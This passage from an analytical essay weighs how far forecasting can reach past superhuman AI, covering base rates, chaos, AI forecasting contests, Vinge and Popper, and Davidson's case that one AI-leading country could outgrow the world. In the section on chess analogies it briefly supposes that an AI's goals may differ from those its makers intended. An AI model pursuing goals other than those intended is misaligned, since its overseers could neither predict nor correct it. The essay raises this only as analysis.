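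Tetlock and colleagues checked whether forecasters reason this way. They broadly did, but people who gave an event a 10% chance or more over the first five years usually raised their estimates too little for the later periods. For example, the proliferation experts in the 1997 group gave, on average, a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, 11% within 25 years and 40% within 100, each of which implies a risk of about 0.5% a year. The non-experts gave 13% for ten years and 42% for 100, which implies a risk of 1.4% a year in the first decade but about 0.5% a year over the whole century.

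Nobody used a nuclear weapon in combat between 1997 and 2022, so the experts scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the non-experts would have scored better, although neither group would have reasoned differently. Even with a risk of 1.4% a year, the world had about a 70% chance of getting through those 25 years safely, so this one outcome can't settle which group had the better estimate.

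The formula also assumes that *f* stays constant. Suppose the risk is 1% a year for ten years and then rises to 10%. The chance of 25 years passing without the event is 0.99¹⁰ × 0.90¹⁵, or about 19%, so the chance of the event is 81% instead of 22%. Nothing in the first ten years would distinguish the two cases, so a forecaster who assumed a constant 1% would have an excellent record for that decade and then underestimate the annual risk by a factor of ten.

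Someone who doesn't know whether the rate will rise can still make a good forecast. If they give that rise a 10% chance, the overall risk over 25 years is 0.9 × 22% + 0.1 × 81%, or about 28%. The 10% has to come from an argument about why the rate might change, because the record of past events contains no information about it.

Economic rankings move slowly for a similar reason. If one economy is 50% larger than another, and the smaller one grows two percentage points a year faster, it needs about 20 years to catch up. If it grows 20 points faster, it needs a little over two years. The ranking is easy to forecast only while differences in growth rates stay as small as they have usually been.

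Tetlock and colleagues reasonably argue that giving past rates no weight amounts to being certain that everything has changed. Most people who expect advanced AI to transform the economy are not certain of that, so they should probably mix the old rates with new ones, as in the 28% example.

### When small errors grow

Forecasts can also fail when the rules of a system stay exactly the same, as weather forecasts do because small errors in the data keep growing. An error that begins at size *e*₀ and grows at rate λ has size *e*₀e^(λ*t*) after time *t*. If the largest tolerable error is Δ, the horizon is

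*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/*e*₀).

Making the data 100 times more accurate divides *e*₀ by 100, which adds ln(100)/λ, or about 4.6/λ, to the horizon, however long it already was. If errors double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day, so the gain is about 13 days. To gain another 13 days, forecasters would need data 100 times more accurate again.

Weather forecasts become random at about 15 days, according to Hindustan Times. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the smallest disturbances in the atmosphere grow fastest, so each improvement in the data extends forecasts by less than the one before, and the total extension never passes a fixed limit.

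Nobody has measured λ, the rate at which errors grow, for politics, and it presumably differs between political outcomes. If political errors doubled every year, data 100 times more accurate would extend forecasts by six to seven years. If change became faster, λ would rise and the extension would shrink. In the 25-year study, however, errors on nuclear weapons rose so slowly that weather seems a poor comparison. Strong forces probably hold some political outcomes in place. For example, an assassination might bring down a government without moving a border.

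The Mellers comparison is also hard to reconcile with a tight limit set by chaos. Superforecasters read much the same news as everyone else, yet their forecasts 300 days ahead were as accurate as other people's forecasts 60 days ahead. This would have been impossible if ordinary forecasters had already been at the limit. Some of what seemed unpredictable to them was therefore only difficult to predict, and an AI might be able to predict more of it.

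### Can AI forecasters see further?

In July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, which compares AI and human forecasters on the same kinds of questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Some questions come from data series such as share prices, where an AI benefits from looking up and processing many numbers. Others come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and often require judgment about something that has not happened before. On the market questions, the best system, from Cassi AI, ranked slightly above the median superforecaster. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the answers of several models.

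The superforecasters' predictions in this comparison are out of date. The institute last collected them in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer AI forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares steadily improving AI systems with a fixed set of human forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the objection, but the institute accepts that its adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

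Live contests avoid that problem. On 5 September 2026, an AI became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, told Hindustan Times that building it took less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars. The humans in the cup were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. In a separate tournament in spring 2026, Metaculus compared bots with professional forecasters on questions about events between January and May. The professionals scored higher, but by a margin small enough to be noise. This suggests that AI forecasters are at least close to the best humans in accuracy, and they are much cheaper.

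It is less clear that language models can forecast further ahead. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared them with prediction markets at different times before each event. Several models beat the markets when the event was still far off, which is encouraging for longer forecasts, but the markets did better near the end because they absorbed breaking news faster. *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025) is less encouraging. It used language models to combine the forecasts that economists give to the European Central Bank. The result was better than a simple average for one year ahead, especially for growth, but most of the advantage disappeared for two years ahead. The economists' own two-year forecasts were poor, so the models had little useful information to combine. An AI that did its own research might do better.

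#### Conditional questions

Predicting wealth and power after advanced AI requires a conditional forecast, which predicts one thing on the assumption that another has happened. For example, if superhuman AI is on sale by 2030, which country will have the largest economy in 2040? When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models on conditional questions in about 2025, the models did significantly worse than on ordinary ones and seemed partly to misinterpret the questions. Newer models are probably better, but researchers have not yet published good measurements.

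Conditional questions are hard to score even when the forecaster understands them. There is no result if the condition never comes true, and even if it does, nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a party tends to win elections during recessions. A forecaster could then correctly say that the economy is more likely to be weak if that party wins, although the party did nothing to weaken it.

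*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests forecasters on Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which civilisations compete over centuries. Researchers can save the game, change one detail and play on from the same point, so they can ask a forecaster what difference the change will make and then check the answer. They can also run the game as far ahead as they like and produce rare disasters on demand. Tetlock and colleagues had recommended simulations for the same purpose, because real history supplies only one run. But Freeciv has fixed rules written by its programmers, so predicting it a hundred turns ahead does not show that a forecaster could cope if the rules changed.

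Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little. This works well when rates are steady, but it makes them slow to notice when a rate has risen. AI progress may be a case where the rate has changed. In Todd's review, superforecasters had underestimated it by more than AI experts had.

#### How much accuracy is left to gain?

If most political events are like coin tosses, AI forecasters will soon stop improving, because even a perfect forecaster can't predict a fair coin. Daniel Reeves expects this plateau, and argues in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (July 2026) that most things people want to predict are about as hard to predict as next month's weather. He expects AI to become only slightly better than the best humans over the next couple of years, though he concedes that a superintelligence might be different.

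His evidence comes largely from sport. In *Prediction Without Markets*, Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010) studied more than 7,000 American football games, along with baseball games and films. The Las Vegas betting market's predictions of the final margin were off by about 13.3 points on average. A simple model that used only which team was at home and how often each had won recently did just 3% worse, so what gamblers knew about injuries, tactics and weather had improved their predictions very little.

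Scott Alexander, who gives about 70% odds that AI will go well beyond the best humans, replied to Reeves in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (August 2026). He points out that the 3% looks small only because football is so hard to predict. A model based only on which team was at home was off by 14.5 points. Adding the teams' records reduced the error by 0.8 points, and the betting market reduced it by another 0.4. So all the other information reflected in the market improved the forecast half as much as the teams' records did. Leagues also try to keep games uncertain, with salary caps and rules that give weak teams the first choice of new players, because people don't want to watch a game when they already know who will win, but nobody tries to keep wars or elections uncertain.

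Alexander also compares Brier scores. In football, the betting market improves on a 50% guess by about 0.04. On Metaculus's mostly political questions, professional forecasters improve on it by about 0.13. This is good evidence that politics is more predictable than football, at least for the questions on Metaculus. It is weaker evidence that forecasters could still improve a lot, because some of those questions are easy (the United States is very unlikely to bomb Canada next month). Easy questions increase the average improvement over a 50% guess but leave no room for a better forecaster to improve further. Neither set of figures shows how much of the remaining error comes from chance and how much from ignorance, which is what the dispute is about.

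According to a summary of the essay, Alexander thinks that even gains of perhaps 4 to 12 percentage points on prediction markets could be enormously useful. He also suggests that chance plays almost no part in some long-range questions. He thinks someone who fully understood both AI and economics could largely work out whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. He's right that a distant outcome isn't necessarily random, but his claim about jobs seems too strong, since governments could pass laws to protect them, and a forecaster would have to predict those laws too.

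#### Months, not decades

All of these tests of AI cover short periods. The Metaculus Cup lasts about four months. On ForecastBench, a new system can enter the main rankings 50 days after it submits its forecasts, and in March 2026 most questions with known answers had the shortest horizons, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks humans still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check.

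Recent evidence about human forecasters covers about three years, which is longer than any of the AI contests but much shorter than the periods over which economic dominance would matter. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject specialists made forecasts about AI, nuclear war and other long-term dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on the 38 questions that could be scored by mid-2025.

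Researchers may be able to run a better test without waiting decades. AI companies already give their forecasting models old news and ask them to predict what happened next. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 1997, ask it Tetlock's questions about nuclear weapons and borders, and score its answers immediately. They would have to be sure that the training text contained nothing written later, since a single mention of Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests would give away an answer.

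## Does it follow from superhuman intelligence that its results cannot be predicted?

Suppose an AI that had read nothing written after 1997 predicted the next 25 years of politics almost perfectly. Some people would still think this was no evidence that the world after superhuman AI can be predicted, because nobody more intelligent than a human took part in those events. The best-known argument for this view comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer.

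### Vinge's argument

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within about thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that animals mostly adapt at the speed of natural selection, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can test ideas in their heads. Minds that could test ideas faster still, and design their own successors, would differ from us as much as we differ from other animals. Vinge called their arrival "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

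Faster change would make forecasts go out of date sooner, but it would not make them impossible. In an email debate about Vinge's idea (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson suggested that the economy might double every two years or so once computers did most of the thinking. The world economy now takes roughly 25 years to double. If forecasts go wrong in proportion to how much the economy has grown, a forecast that would now stay accurate for ten years would stay accurate for about ten months.

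Vinge was more concerned with minds of a better kind than with faster ones. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would reach any human insight, and he thought the gap between humans and "strongly superhuman" minds might be as deep as the one between dogs and humans. He could only compare what would happen a month or two after such minds appeared to the rise of humankind among the animals.

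Vinge varied in how unpredictable he said the results of superhuman intelligence would be. In *Singular Visionary*, an interview first published in the 1990s, Kelly (2010) quotes him as saying that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". In the 1998 debate he claimed only that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* was similarly mild, but Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described events after the Singularity "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". The mild version is very probably true, but it isn't a reason to give up forecasting. Hanson complained in 1998 that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

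### Three schools, and a phrase that may not be Vinge's

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI writer and researcher who also took part in the 1998 debate, later tried to separate the ideas people had attached to the word "singularity" into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one (Yudkowsky, 2007).

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology helps to produce more technology, so change speeds up | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict when new technologies will arrive | Ray Kurzweil and others |
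| Event horizon | Minds better than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | The future after such minds is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can design still smarter ones | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement, until physical limits stop the process | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky points out that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099 can't also believe that superhuman AI makes the future absolutely unpredictable. Vinge's own argument has a similar difficulty, because he predicted that superhuman minds would build even more capable ones.

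"Event horizon" is a misleading name for Vinge's view. An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from within which no light can escape, whereas the singularity lies at the centre, where the equations of general relativity break down. Vinge's 1993 essay, which people usually cite for the phrase, mentions neither black holes nor event horizons, though he may have used the phrase elsewhere. In a 1983 magazine article, quoted in a science fiction dictionary's entry for *Singularity*, he compared the coming change to the "knotted space-time at the center" of a black hole. When Michael Lorrey, another participant in the 1998 debate, wrote of an "event horizon", Vinge replied that he preferred "singularity" to "horizon", which suggested to him the kind of change that people had adapted to before. Brand's *The Singularity* (1999) then used "event horizon" in its account of Vinge's idea,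 eight years before Yudkowsky made it the name of a school of thought.

The two metaphors suggest different kinds of ignorance. Physics still works at an event horizon, but no signal from inside can reach someone outside. At a singularity, current theory fails, and physicists hope to replace it with a better one. In his 1998 replies to critics, Vinge accepted that he had meant a kind of "prediction horizon", but he explained it as a place where a simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. On that reading, people might still learn something about what lies beyond the horizon if they found the better model.

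### Predicting moves and predicting results

Yudkowsky illustrates the strong claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who always knew where Deep Blue would move could play as well as Deep Blue, simply by making those moves. The general argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who could predict every move of a more capable mind could do as well as that mind, by making the same moves.
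2. No human can do as well as a superhuman AI.
3. Therefore no human can predict every move of a superhuman AI.

A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a page in an online encyclopedia about AI and mathematics, questioned its opening premise by suggesting that someone could work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper and so predict its exact moves. This is correct in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A person who checked one position a minute, without sleeping, would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its calculations. In practice, a company can run a copy of its AI on a test problem and watch what it does. The argument therefore applies to people working without such help.

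Even for those people, the conclusion is only about moves. To conclude that nobody can predict the results, we would also have to assume that predicting a result requires first predicting the moves that lead to it, which chess shows is false.

Suppose an amateur can guess a champion's next move 40% of the time. The chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is far less than one in a trillion. The amateur can nevertheless be almost certain of losing. Chess ratings put a number on this. If the stronger player's rating is higher by *d* points, the share of the available points that this player should win, counting a draw as half a point, is

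*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A champion whose rating is 1,200 points higher than an amateur's should win about 99.9% of the points.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argues that people who can't predict Kasparov's chess moves can still predict that he will win. He imagines Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster, "Mr. G". An amateur guessing the next move would look for the best move on the board and give the same answer for either player. Believing that Kasparov is better changes only who the amateur expects to win. *Vingean uncertainty* makes the general claim that as a program becomes more intelligent, we become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the final outcome.

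### Where the chess reply stops working

The amateur knows that the champion wants to win. Suppose there were a 30% chance that someone had paid the champion to lose. The amateur's confidence in the result would fall from 99.9% to about 70%, and more skill on the champion's part would not raise it again. In general, the probability of a result is

*P*(result) = Σ *P*(goal) × *P*(result | goal),

where the sum runs over all the goals the AI might have. If forecasters give their best guess about an AI's goals a 20% chance, as Lifland roughly did for the AI in *AI 2027*, they can't be very confident about the outcome unless many of the other possible goals would lead to the same place. Some probably would. An AI that wanted to cure diseases and an AI that wanted to make money could both use more computing power. But that predicts what they would acquire on the way and not what they would do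 with it.

The amateur also knows what counts as winning and what the players may do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't upset the board. People competing for wealth and power can change or break the rules, for example by rewriting the tax laws or seizing a rival's factories. Predicting that the smarter player will win also requires a contest that rewards skill, unlike roulette, where a genius has no advantage.

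The chess reply is weakest when the opponents are about equally good. Deep Blue's programmers knew it would try to win, but it lost its 1996 match against Kasparov by 4 to 2 and won the following year by only 3½ to 2½. When *d* is zero, the rating formula gives each player 50%, whether they are two beginners or two superhuman machines. A client can expect to do better in court with a very good lawyer than with a bad one, but not if the other side hires someone just as good. Once anyone can buy superhuman AI, many companies will be in that position, and so will many of the governments and parties competing for power.

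Someone watching two chess champions can't predict who will win, but knows that neither is likely to give away a queen by accident. Competition between capable opponents makes careless mistakes rare, so some outcomes are unlikely even when the winner is hard to predict.

### Popper's older argument

Decades before Vinge, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that new knowledge makes history unpredictable. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacks the belief that history follows laws that let people predict its course. He reasons in the preface that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that no scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow. He concludes that nobody can predict the course of history, at least so far as it depends on new knowledge.

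The argument depends mostly on its claim about knowledge. Popper wrote that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", since otherwise we would know it today. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated this with a Stone Age conversation in which someone predicts the invention of the wheel. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the speaker describes the rim, spokes and axle, and so invents the wheel instead of predicting it.

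Popper thought this applied to machines as well. No predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can work out its own future results before it reaches them, and neither can a society of predictors. This limits how much superhuman AIs could forecast, even though the argument about moves seemed to leave forecasting open to them. An AI might foresee much of what people will discover, but if the future depends on what AIs of its own kind will discover, it faces the same problem people face now.

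The main objection is that one can often predict that people will solve a problem without knowing how they will do it. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year and reach about 65,000 by 1975. He was roughly right, although he could not have described the inventions this would require. Vinge similarly based his dates for superhuman intelligence largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, without knowing how anyone would build such an intelligence.

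Popper's argument also can't show that everything shaped by new knowledge is unpredictable. New medicines and contraceptives affect population, yet the 1980 forecast of the world's population in 2000 was only about 4% too high. Popper himself accepted some social forecasts, including economic predictions of what will happen under stated conditions. His argument is strongest against forecasts that depend on the content of a particular discovery, such as a weapon that gives its owner a decisive advantage. Faster research would produce more such discoveries each decade, so the argument would probably matter more after superhuman AI than it did in 1957.

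### What Vinge's critics thought they could still predict

In 1998 Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea from about a dozen writers and researchers, and Vinge answered them. Vinge noted that, until then, people had mostly objected that machines would never equal human minds. The commenters in Hanson's collection more often objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, objected that nobody would have a reason to try to improve a wholly unknowable world. This shows why the question matters, but it doesn't show that Vinge was wrong. Bostrom more usefully suggested asking what the AI's makers would value, because a superintelligence with their values would be very good at realising them. This repeats the reasoning of the chess reply, and it works only if the AI has the values its makers intended and no equal rival opposes it.

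Michael Nielsen, a physicist, looked for limits that no intelligence could overcome, such as the apparent impossibility of sending signals faster than light. Vinge agreed that some goals are out of reach for anyone. But physical limits rule out very few predictions about who will be rich, and Nielsen wasn't sure that people could foresee much about social, political and economic institutions, which are hard to forecast even now.

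Max More, another of the critics, expected a superintelligence to need money and people's cooperation, and so to work largely at the pace of existing organisations. This is plausible for a single AI in a human economy, but less so once AIs can cooperate with one another and run companies themselves.

In the email debate, the programmer Hal Finney took up the popular comparison between humans and insects. He pointed out that butterflies know nothing about human society but avoid people quite successfully, because it is enough for them to treat any large animal as a possible threat. Perhaps we could likewise predict a few simple things about superhuman minds. But a butterfly that flies away from a person with a net has no defence against a new insecticide, or against a farmer who ploughs up its meadow. Natural selection also had a very long time to adapt insects to large animals, while people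 would have no comparable time to learn about superhuman AI.

Hanson doubted the comparison with simpler animals. A goldfish can't understand people because it can't think in general terms about anything. Humans can, so he thought they could understand much about a more capable mind, at least in outline and with enough explanation. He expected prediction to become gradually harder further into the future, as in ordinary forecasting, rather than to stop at Vinge's wall. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this view and had come to find it more plausible, though his intuition still favoured the stronger claim. Asked in 2010 whether people knew any more about the world after the singularity, he still answered "no", because he thought the intelligence of its leading players would be beyond us (Vinge, 2010).

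Hanson replies that forecasters should keep using economics and the other social sciences until they have a specific reason to think a theory has failed. Many economic theories don't assume that intelligence is limited to the human level. Suppose two companies use superhuman AI to provide the same service, and it costs each of them $1 per customer. If one charges $3, the other can take its customers by charging $2.90, and this can continue until the price is close to $1. An economist can predict that without understanding how either AI works. Economists often assume that people calculate their interests perfectly, and superhuman AIs may come closer to this than people do. Hanson later applied standard economics in this way in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a competitive society of copied human minds.

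We already have some experience predicting things that no one person understands. Damien Sullivan observed in the 1998 debate that large companies make products too complicated for any one person to grasp fully, such as the Boeing 747. Economists can still say something useful about how an aircraft maker will respond if the price of aluminium doubles. But the comparison is limited because people run Boeing, and we know a good deal about what people want.

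The example of the two companies also shows that a theory can apply without giving a single answer. If the companies expect to compete for years, each may keep its price at $3 for fear of starting a price war. Standard game theory allows this outcome as well as the low price, and cleverer companies might be better at reaching it without an explicit agreement. Even when the theory predicts the price, it doesn't predict which company will be larger. To predict that, an economist would need to know how the companies differ, such as in their costs or access to chips.

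Hanson also worried that the word "unknowable" was a "mental block" that kept capable people who believed it from thinking past a certain point. He asked Vinge to rebuke fans who criticised others for trying. Vinge replied that he enjoyed such speculation himself, and that if the change came slowly, engaging in it would be "a matter of life and death".

### How much of the argument survives

Vinge's argument is a good reason not to expect a detailed account of what superhuman AIs will invent or how they will pursue their aims, and Popper's is some reason to doubt that better forecasters could give one. Neither argument shows that the results are unpredictable. If only one government had superhuman AI and its aims were well known, an observer could be fairly confident that it would gain on its rivals, much as the amateur can be confident that the champion will win.

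If several governments had equally good AI systems, the systems' intelligence would give none of them an advantage over the others. The observer would then have to compare the governments' other resources, such as chips, electricity and capital, and work out whether a small lead in those would grow or shrink. Vinge's argument does not rule out this calculation, and economists have models for attempting it.

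## Could the country that leads in AI outgrow the rest of the world?

Countries that grow at the same rate keep their shares of world output, so a lead in AI would let one country outgrow the others only if it kept growing faster than they did. Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of advanced AI, thinks this could happen. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), he asks whether a country could dominate the world just by growing, without attacking anyone or breaking international rules. He calls the essay "speculative and tentative".

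### How a lead could widen

Today a country can buy more machines but can't buy more workers in the same way. Each extra machine adds less output than the one before, because there are fewer people to run it. AGI, together with robots that do physical work, would remove that limit. A country could spend its output on chips and robots, then spend some of the extra output they produce on still more of them.

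If doubling the number of robots and factories doubles output, this loop alone would make the economy grow at a high but constant rate. But a second loop already exists, in which a larger economy pays for more research, and the resulting technology makes every robot more productive. With both loops running, Davidson expects superexponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising.

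His charts use a simple case in which the growth rate is proportional to output. An economy that starts with output *Y*₀ then has, after *t* years,

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *k* is the strength of the feedback. Suppose *k* is 0.02, the leader starts with an output of 1.0 and the follower with 0.8.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate |
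|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 2% | 1.6% |
| 25 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 4% | 2.7% |
| 45 | 10 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 20% | 5.7% |
| 49 | 50 | 3.7 | 13.5 | 100% | 7.4% |

The follower reaches every level of output exactly 12.5 years after the leader, but the same delay means a larger relative gap in output as growth speeds up. Davidson gives a similar example. A country whose economy is 50% larger than another's is about 14 years ahead if both grow at 3% a year. If both economies later double every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large.

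The result depends heavily on how growth responds to size. More generally, let the growth rate be *kY*^*a*. In the example *a* is 1, but any positive value makes the larger economy pull away. If *a* is zero, both economies grow at the same constant rate, so the ratio of their sizes never changes. If *a* is negative, growth slows as economies get larger, and the follower catches up. Nobody can measure *a* for an economy run by AI, because no such economy exists yet.

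### Why the formula must fail

Under the formula, the leader's output becomes infinite in year 50 and negative after that. Neither is possible in a real economy, so something, such as a shortage of energy or materials, must slow growth at some earlier date, which can't be calculated from the formula.

Suppose the limit is 50 times the leader's original output. The leader reaches it in year 49, when it is 13.5 times as large as the follower, and stops growing. The follower reaches the same limit 12.5 years later, and the two are then equal. If the limit is 400 times the original output, the leader is briefly about 100 times as large, but the follower still catches up after 12.5 years. A higher limit increases the size of the lead but not its duration, so this growth alone does not produce lasting dominance.

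The timing is also very sensitive to *k*. Raising *k* by a tenth, from 0.02 to 0.022, moves the blow-up from year 50 to about year 45. If the true value were 0.022, a forecaster who used 0.02 would expect the leader to be 3.5 times as large as the follower in year 45, when it would actually be 26 times as large. In year 0, the only sign of the mistake would be that the leader was growing at 2.2% instead of 2%.

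The forecaster would at least correctly predict which country ends up ahead, as long as *k* was the same for both. But if *k* were 0.026 for the follower and 0.02 for the leader, the follower would overtake the leader in about year 42. At the start, the follower would grow at 2.1% a year and the leader at 2.0%, a difference that national statistics could easily miss.

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a formula of almost exactly this kind to 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years. The formula had a typical error of about 7% and implied that the population would become infinite in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. They jokingly chose Friday, 13 November as the date. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, von Foerster did not believe the population would become infinite.

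That Friday has now passed, with a little over eight billion people alive. The formula gives about 7 billion for 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion, and around 50 billion for 2023, when there were about 8 billion. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds that this type of growth fitted the data well from 1700 to 2000 but not afterwards. Three centuries of good fit did not help anyone predict when it would end. Growth slowed largely because people had fewer children, which the formula could not represent.

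### Half of the world economy

Davidson first considers the objection that trading partners grow together, so the trading bloc matters more than the country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with everyone else, the rest of the world would have the larger economy and would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

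Davidson thinks AI might take the United States past half of world output. Britain's share rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. The ratio of American output to the rest of the world's is now 1 to 3. If that ratio rose eightfold, to 8 to 3, the United States would produce about 72% of world output. The same rise would give China two-thirds. This is weak evidence, because Britain's rise took four centuries and still left it far short of half, and because a share of 1% is much easier to multiply by eight than a share of 25%.

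A bloc of countries could produce more than half of world output sooner than a single country could. By Davidson's rounded figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce about 50.5%. Without Canada, their share would be less than half.

Members of such a bloc might also fear setting a precedent. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the economy can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the other 25, and people who foresee this may refuse to begin. Davidson replies that members might take the risk anyway, or use AI to make promises that they couldn't break. He finds two other replies more convincing. A shared ideology, such as democracy, could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. The ideology reply seems doubtful for the bloc just described, because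 the United States would produce about half of the bloc's output and its allies would have good reason to wonder whether it would outgrow them next.

A further objection is that no country can make everything it needs. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and if America stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows. Davidson supposes that a sudden break cuts everyone's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and it would make up the loss in about 19 months if its output doubled every year, or about 11 days if it doubled every week. The country could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to leave to get better terms.

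But the losses might not be equal. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of its output, and the rest of the world lost half, the two would then produce the same amount.

### Copying and the decision to prevent it

Davidson is least sure about diffusion, the spread of technology from the leader to other countries. Other countries can copy technology that the leader has to discover, which is partly why Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods in the twentieth century. AI is also hard to keep secret. Just by announcing o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, OpenAI made similar models easier to build, and the Chinese company DeepSeek soon copied and improved on American training methods. A company can train its own model on the answers of another company's model that it pays to use, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to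 see how it works.

The economic loss from leaving world trade might last only a few months or years, but copying would continue for as long as the leader's companies sold their products abroad. They would want to sell, because the United States would have a great deal of AI labour but only a minority of the world's workers, factories and raw materials. In Davidson's example, American AI systems tell German workers how to build robots in existing German factories, and those robots then build more robots in Germany. If several American AI companies compete for the work, the Germans may keep most of the profit.

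The American government could ban such sales. A ban would make the country poorer at first and might send customers to Chinese AI companies, but it would raise America's eventual share of world output. Many Americans would object to excluding other democracies. Davidson thinks a government might still exclude them if a small group seized power with the help of obedient AI systems. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their existing export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. China could lead a similar bloc.

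Forecasting economic dominance is therefore partly political forecasting, because even an economist who knew the exact values of *a* and *k* would have to predict whether a government would try to block diffusion and whether it would succeed.

The American government has already restricted access to AI. Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* reports that when Anthropic released a Claude Mythos model to selected users in April 2026, the first list included no firm or government outside the United States. The government intervened when Anthropic wanted to expand access. It later used export controls in a dispute with the company, which effectively cut off global access to Claude Fable 5. By late May a handful of American firms had a two-month head start. The government was worried about security and a shortage of computing power, and nothing suggests that it was trying to outgrow other countries,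 but the episode makes it more plausible that a government could quickly block the diffusion of AI, at least for a few months.

Some people think the leader would hardly need to block anything. A commenter on Forethought's essay, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued that copying would be too slow. If AI made the leader's progress 100 times faster, six months would bring 50 years of ordinary progress. Human engineers abroad would still need months to work out how a new product was made, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also become harder once only AI systems held the secrets. On these assumptions, the commenter thought that even Israel might outgrow the rest of the world with a six-month lead, if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

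Davidson replied that AI would also do the copying, and that it is easier to start from a finished product than from nothing. The two then realised that the commenter was assuming only one country had superhuman AI, while Davidson was assuming that others could buy or build something nearly as good. Davidson accepted that a German company using Chinese AI six months behind the leader's might be too slow. But he expected such companies to get equally good AI once the leader's software stopped improving so quickly, perhaps with years of factory-building still to come.

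Davidson's assumption fits the world after superhuman AI becomes widely available. The commenter's argument is about the months or years before that. If the commenter is right, one country may already be dominant by the time other countries can buy the technology.

### Making the lead permanent

When technology reaches its limits, a leader stops growing and others catch up, as in the example with a limit of 50. Davidson suggests that the leader could prevent this by first claiming unowned resources, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so an economy that could capture the rest might grow by a factor of about a billion.

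Claiming resources in space could either preserve a country's dominance or create it. A country that produces 90% of world output and claims 90% of the solar system's resources would keep its 90% share even after everyone else had matched its technology. This would be a case of lock-in, a state of affairs that is very likely to last for a very long time once reached. Alternatively, if whoever gets to space first can take nearly everything, a country with 60% of world output might claim more than 90% of the resources and become dominant that way. Davidson leaves open whether the first to arrive could take so much.

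Other countries would have strong reasons to stop this. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids governments from claiming territory in space, although a country about to dominate the world might ignore it. Rivals might also threaten war. The American economy is already more than ten times the size of Russia's, but Russia's nuclear weapons prevent the United States from dictating to it. Davidson deliberately leaves military force out of his argument, so his conclusion describes what a country could do if nobody used force to stop it.

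### Could one company do it?

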